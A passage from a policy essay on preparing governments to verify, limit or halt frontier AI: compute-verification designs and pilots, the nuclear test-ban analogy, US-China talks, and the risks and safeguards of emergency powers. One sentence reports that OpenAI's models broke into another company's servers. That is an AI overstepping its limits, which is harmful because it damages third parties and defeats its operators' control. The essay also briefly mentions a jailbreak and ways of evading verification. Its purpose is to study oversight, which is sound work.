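The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. Developers increasingly have models generate their own training data, and in reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times before each update, so much of the computation in such training is inference. An inspector who saw only inference at one site could not rule out that the output was being used to train a model elsewhere.

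The verification article of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires operators to power off their chips whenever inspectors cannot be confident how the chips are being used. A government that wants the option of a mild halt, with some chips still running, therefore has more reason to fund verification research than one willing to switch everything off.

### Demonstrations, pilots and treaties

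A laboratory demonstration tests one component on equipment the researchers control, against tricks they thought of themselves. A verification pilot runs the whole system in a working data centre with real workloads, while outsiders try to defeat it. Under a treaty in force, the host must also admit inspectors, and governments have agreed what happens after a violation.

Kimpson's experiment was a demonstration, but much of the other work so far consists of designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Passive glass splitters copy the light in the fibre-optic cables, and the system keeps a short mathematical fingerprint of each message, which inspectors can later compare with the declared work. A gateway device removes hidden signals from the traffic. Neither side has to trust a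 processor that the other supplied. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* presents a wider system on the same principle, for use between rival states. Its author accepts that it does nothing about data centres the inspectors don't know exist. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya, about August 2026) reported that researchers had mostly agreed on the simplest system worth building. The operator would declare its work, and inspectors would check the declaration using devices that engineers can add to existing data centres and a small cluster that can send out very little data.

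Two companies are moving towards pilots. The hardware firm Amodo is combining network taps with the rerunning of declared work on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is the closest anyone has come to a test against a state, but the system is far from complete. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists several components as not on track, including the security of the servers that would rerun declared work, and attacks on the rerunning method have not started. Within 18 months, Lucid aims to have a complete system installed in a commercial-grade data centre and attacked by a paid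 team. Both companies sell or develop this technology, so their timetables may be optimistic.

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have also run a trial of confidential safety tests, using chip features that keep each party's data hidden from the others. It was a useful test of secrecy, but the participants were cooperating and none was trying to cheat. Some proposals can't be tested yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, for example, finds no prototype of a system that would let a large training run start only after several governments had given signed approval.

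As of early December 2026, nobody has published a test in which a verification system withstood an attacker who had a state's money and engineers and controlled the building. Inspectors remain the most familiar tool. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include verification features inside chips.

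### The nuclear test ban

Scientists faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismometer. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water in 1963, they left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections.

Technical work continued without a treaty. From 1976, a group of scientific experts in Geneva designed a system for sharing seismic data, and stations in 37 countries tested it for two months in late 1984. Larger trials followed in 1991 and 1995. In 1986, American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Their project showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments on its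 territory.

The governments then ran a pilot, the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans put a cable in a hole beside the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure explosions. They ratified it in 1990, with new rules for on-site measurement.

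The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and nine have not. These include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. An organisation in Vienna has built the monitoring network anyway, and more than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are running. The network detects tremors, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. It detected all six North Korean tests, from the first in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton and registered at 22 seismic stations, to the last in 2017, which registered at more than 100.

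The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that governments can build and run a verification system for decades while they still disagree about the treaty. But the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. In February 2026, US officials accused China of a small secret nuclear test in June 2020. The treaty's organisation said one of its stations had recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, too weak for it to identify their cause. If the treaty had been in force, a member state could have asked for inspectors to visit the site. AI verification would depend on such visits from the start.

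The comparison with nuclear testing is weakest on signals. An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so a state can monitor a rival from its own territory. A data centre's heat and electricity use may help a satellite find it, but those signals are much the same whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. The sensors therefore have to be inside the building, with the owner's permission. They also put secrets at greater risk, because the traffic between AI chips can contain the model itself, while a seismic record reveals little about how a bomb works. However, a large training run lasts for weeks or months, which gives inspectors many more chances to notice it than they would have with an explosion.

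The computation needed for a dangerous model also falls every year, whereas a kiloton meant the same thing throughout the twenty years between the first meeting of the Geneva experts and the 1996 test ban treaty. Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification system could hold a fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences.

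### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage than the engineering. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. An earlier round, under President Biden, consisted of one meeting in Geneva in 2024.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and the two sides agreed to keep talking (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

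The leaders were less encouraging. Before the Washington summit on 24 September, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. President Xi then said that AI should always remain under human control (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

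An incident line would give officials on both sides regular contacts and a shared vocabulary, but it would not verify anything. On 23 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that governments should begin with agreements any country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's commitments. In January he had told the World Economic Forum that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with geopolitical rivals to slow down, as quoted in tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

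Some critics think the chance for verified controls has passed. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir of Deakin University argues that states now link AI with survival and military advantage, so neither Washington nor Beijing would stop in the hope that the other had. When the United States restricted chip exports, Chinese factories made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year. Amir adds that inspectors cannot examine a model as they would a reactor, because its ingredients are spread across the world economy. Governments should therefore adopt restraints that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping a crisis line open.

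Neither side would stop on trust alone. That is a reason to develop verification, which is meant to make trust unnecessary. Inspectors would concentrate on chips, which remain scarce and are easier to count than data or ideas, so they would not have to examine every ingredient of AI. The proposed alternative, keeping a human in military decisions, may need verification too, because an army that thinks machines react faster than people might gain by removing the human.

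The claim about leverage is partly true. China's chip industry is a growing alternative to American hardware, but its government still wants American chips. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use chips, like the built-in controls that CNAS proposed, could let the United States sell more of them abroad. Washington could then offer China chips in return for inspections, but that offer will lose value as Chinese factories improve.

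## The case against keeping drastic powers ready

Every preparation described so far would also give governments more power over AI companies in ordinary times. Barnett defends the first two premises below in arguing for early action. The case for readiness also depends on the other three, which concern how officials behave once they have the power.

1. Governments may one day need to stop or limit AI at short notice.
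2. They will be able to do so in time only if they have prepared.
3. Officials will use a prepared power only when the danger justifies it.
4. They will give the power up once the danger has passed.
5. The preparations will do little harm in the meantime.

### A hypothetical danger and a yearly bill

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but a government has to pay for readiness every year. *When the flooding cannot be stopped* (De Backer, 2026) reports that President Trump called the warnings a hoax in September 2026. A milder sceptic could point out that the accidents feared during the genetic engineering scare of the 1970s never happened.

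The danger has been less hypothetical since July, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, although the damage was limited. The public cost is also fairly small. The Institute for Progress's full budget for CAISI is $84 million a year, and the highest estimate for running location landmarks is $12.5 million. Together they would cost about $1 billion over ten years, which would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion loss by one percentage point. But this leaves out companies' costs and the price of redesigning chips, so the objection is stronger against new hardware than against hiring testers.

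Some people who take the danger seriously worry that governments will talk about readiness instead of acting now. Axios reported that Trump has said "we always have something to stop them", but Colgan and colleagues concluded that US officials could not cut a data centre's power both quickly and lawfully. Wintermeier, of the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think* that the metaphor obscures how models work and how they get out of control. A politician who believes a kill switch would work has less reason to fund testing or require incident reports.

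It is hard to find evidence that talk of readiness displaces other measures. Much of the work of preparing emergency controls also overlaps with ordinary oversight, since the testers whose findings would justify an emergency order also examine models in normal times. A government could guard against false comfort by publishing how long each control would take to impose, as the United States does for resuming nuclear tests. Anyone who thinks, like Scher and colleagues, that states should stop frontier development today will still find readiness inadequate.

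### Powers that are easy to use

The best evidence on how officials use standby powers comes from states of emergency. Nine in ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2016). The two economists have since studied how governments use these provisions.

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about one in seven, to be unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones, and emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those after natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more common in countries in recession and in countries whose constitutions allowed an emergency on more grounds.

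In a second study, *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. This surprised them, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

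Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) report in *Covid and the Constitution* that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that permissive emergency provisions raised the risk. Puzzlingly, a stronger rule of law also raised it, perhaps because independent courts are more willing to find that a government has broken the law.

These findings are all correlations, and countries with loose provisions may differ in other ways. The findings count against vague grounds and low hurdles, but do not show that a government with trained staff and tested procedures acts more often. The United States has stayed ready to test nuclear weapons for more than thirty years without testing one, and has registered men for a draft since 1980 without drafting any.

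Those two measures would do a president serious political damage, however. Economic sanctions do little at home, and presidents routinely impose them under the emergency powers act of 1977. Suspending one company's model is closer to a sanction, while a national halt is closer to the draft. The mildest controls are therefore the most likely to be overused. The summer of 2026 fits that pattern, since the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model within two weeks of the June order, and OpenAI complied.

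### Emergencies that outlast their cause

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four outdated national emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, as Little recounts on the History channel's website. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog POGO, lists the act's safeguards. An emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, and Congress would regularly consider whether to end it, which it could do without the president's signature.

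In 1983 the Supreme Court held in another case that Congress cannot overrule the executive in this way without giving the president a chance to veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

Presidents have renewed national emergencies freely. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the number in effect at 48 in early 2026. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows that the president extended it again in November 2025.

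Congress has ended only one national emergency. Members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies by February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service report *National Emergencies Act* (Greene 2025). The only one to become law ended the Covid-19 emergency on 10 April 2023, more than three years after it began and a month before President Biden had planned to end it. The Senate voted 51–48 in April 2025 to end the emergency behind tariffs on Canada, and the House passed its own resolution in February 2026. Neither vote ended it, because both chambers must pass the same resolution and the president must sign it.

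Long emergencies may also weaken democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, so a usual risk of 2% a year, for example, would rise to 3.5%. The crises that led to the emergencies probably caused some of that increase.

Some emergency powers do end. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, and Lutnick lifted the June controls after 18 days. But he kept the right to reimpose them, and the American record gives no reason to expect officials to give up a power they can renew alone.

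### A power aimed at one company

In late 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to force it to supply the models or to designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as sabotage.

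On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. His department then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

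On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. According to her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might disable its models during a military operation, but the company cannot access them once the department has installed them. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

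The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model could make a military operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority's reading of the law does not require hostile intent, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage.

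The law is therefore unsettled. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The public evidence does not establish that the June export order was partisan too, although the dispute invites that claim. The department had reaffirmed its designation in the first week of June, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, and the order came a week later. But Trump's "woke" remark concerned the military contract, not the Fable 5 jailbreak. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, gave the June warning, and officials soon asked OpenAI to restrict a model as well. The government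 could have answered the suspicion more easily if it had published its reasons.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, ask who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. In February the president and one secretary decided on a ban that reached business unrelated to the military, and the justification came later. In June one secretary decided on an order that covered every foreigner in the world, and the public saw no evidence. Among the bills that would create shutdown orders, only Anthropic's draft would require a judge to decide first.

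One reply to the objection is that in both episodes the government had no specific power to shut down AI but acted anyway, by stretching laws meant for saboteurs and shipments. A narrow AI statute could make this less likely, but only if it barred officials from using the older laws for the same purpose. Otherwise the statute would give a hostile official another option.

### Concentrated chips and departing customers

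Some preparations could do harm even if nobody issued an order. Monitored sites and licence keys would give one authority control of the country's AI chips. Five companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, but they compete with one another, whereas a single licensing authority would have no competitor. This objection hardly applies to a register of chips, which leaves them where they are.

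Keeping such powers ready may also drive customers away. After June, French and British politicians called for AI systems that Washington could not switch off. A country that could shut down its own AI systems might also gain little from that power. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that in September the British government rejected calls for such a power, on the grounds that American systems would still overwhelm a country that had stopped its own.

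The worst outcome would be developers publishing their weights or moving abroad to escape American orders, since that would put models beyond anyone's control. So far the evidence of departures consists mostly of political statements. Clear rules would probably drive away fewer customers than improvised ones. The June order alarmed allies partly because it treated their companies the same as Chinese military users. A control prepared in advance could exempt allied companies from the start.

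### What safeguards cost in time

Safeguards can reduce the risk of abuse, but some of them delay the order. The times below are rough estimates and assume that officials and judges are on call.

| Safeguard | Time added before the order takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prior court approval | 2–24 hours if the judge hears only the government, days or weeks if both sides argue | Judges tend to defer on national security |
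| Expiry date | None | Does little if the same official can renew |
| Renewal by rising majorities | None | A minority can end a justified halt |
| Published reasons | 2–12 hours, plus one or two days if the company may reply first | Some evidence may be secret |
| Compensation | None | The cost may deter a justified order |
| Split control | 1–3 hours with practice, days without | Does little if both officials answer to the president |

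**Prior court approval** makes the government, rather than the company, wait for a judge. Anthropic sued over the designations on 9 March and won a temporary injunction in San Francisco 17 days later, which the judge delayed for another week to allow an appeal, DW reported. In Washington, the appeals court took 28 days to refuse emergency relief and 200 days from the first filing to rule, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court compared the needs of the military with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A judge asked to approve action against a dangerous model might defer to the government just as much. For the fastest emergencies, Congress could copy the rule in its surveillance law that lets the attorney general authorise urgent surveillance and apply to a court within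 seven days.

**Expiry dates** don't slow a government down, but the 48 emergencies show that they fail when the president can renew alone. Rep. Chip Roy's *Article One Act* (2026) would require Congress to approve each renewal. An earlier bill would end a new emergency after 20 session days unless Congress approved it. Bjørnskov and Voigt's book *State of Emergency* cautions that a limit in a statute binds less firmly than one in a constitution, because legislators can change ordinary statutes quickly in a crisis.

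In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposes **renewal by rising majorities**. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature would then have to approve by a simple majority, and every two months or so the requirement would rise, to 60%, 70% and finally 80%. In the House of Representatives, 80% is 348 of 435 members. The rule suits a suspension, because the suspension becomes harder to continue as the emergency becomes less obvious. It would work badly for a halt lasting years, because 21 senators could end the halt. A long halt would need an ordinary law or a treaty instead.

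**Published reasons** would have exposed the weakness of the February designation early. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding of its technology if it had been consulted first. Under her reading of the law, officials may skip advance notice in a real emergency, such as when a terrorist group could move its money. Otherwise they must disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing. Officials could publish a summary of their reasons and show dangerous details, such as the text of a jailbreak, only to a judge.

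**Compensation** would make officials consider what a mistaken order would cost. It could also keep companies willing to report problems. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for birds it destroys to stop avian flu, partly so that they report outbreaks. But a company should not profit from building something dangerous, so it might be fair to compensate companies only when a reviewer later finds the order unjustified. Anthropic estimated that the February measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and the prospect of paying that much could also deter officials from issuing a justified order.

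**Split control** requires two people or bodies to agree. The AI Kill Switch Act does not split the decision, because it asks the Homeland Security Secretary only to consult two other officials. Approval from a second cabinet secretary would probably not have stopped Hegseth in February, since the president publicly condemned Anthropic the same day. The second approval has to come from someone the president cannot easily remove, such as a judge.

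Putting too many hurdles in front of emergency powers can backfire. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that governments more often declared emergencies unlawfully where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because they skipped a vote they expected to lose. An AI law should therefore use safeguards that officials can complete in time.

If a judge takes 24 hours, the written summary 12 and the second official three, doing them one after another adds 39 hours. Giving the company two days to reply brings the total to 87 hours, or about three and a half days. That would add about 1.5% to the 240-day lead time of the best-prepared national ban described earlier. It would be a large increase for a suspension that takes effect in hours, but on the public evidence the Fable 5 case could have waited that long. Only an emergency shutdown clearly could not wait, so it should be the only control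 that officials may use before a judge approves it.

### The preparations least open to abuse

The safest preparations, such as research on verification, skilled testers, rehearsals and published lead times, give officials knowledge without giving them a new way to stop anyone. A register of large clusters is slightly riskier because a hostile official could use it to find targets, though the largest sites are already well known. The safety of a standby authority depends on its trigger and safeguards. Chips that need a licence to run and clusters gathered into a few sites are the riskiest, because they would give a later government control over computing regardless of what the current law allowed.

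A cautious government could therefore start with testers and verification research, which also take years to build. It could leave the legal power as a draft bill, which would delay its use in an emergency by perhaps six weeks while Congress passed it. But legislators in a hurry are less likely to insist on oversight by judges, expiry dates and published reasons, so a law passed in calm conditions may protect better against abuse.
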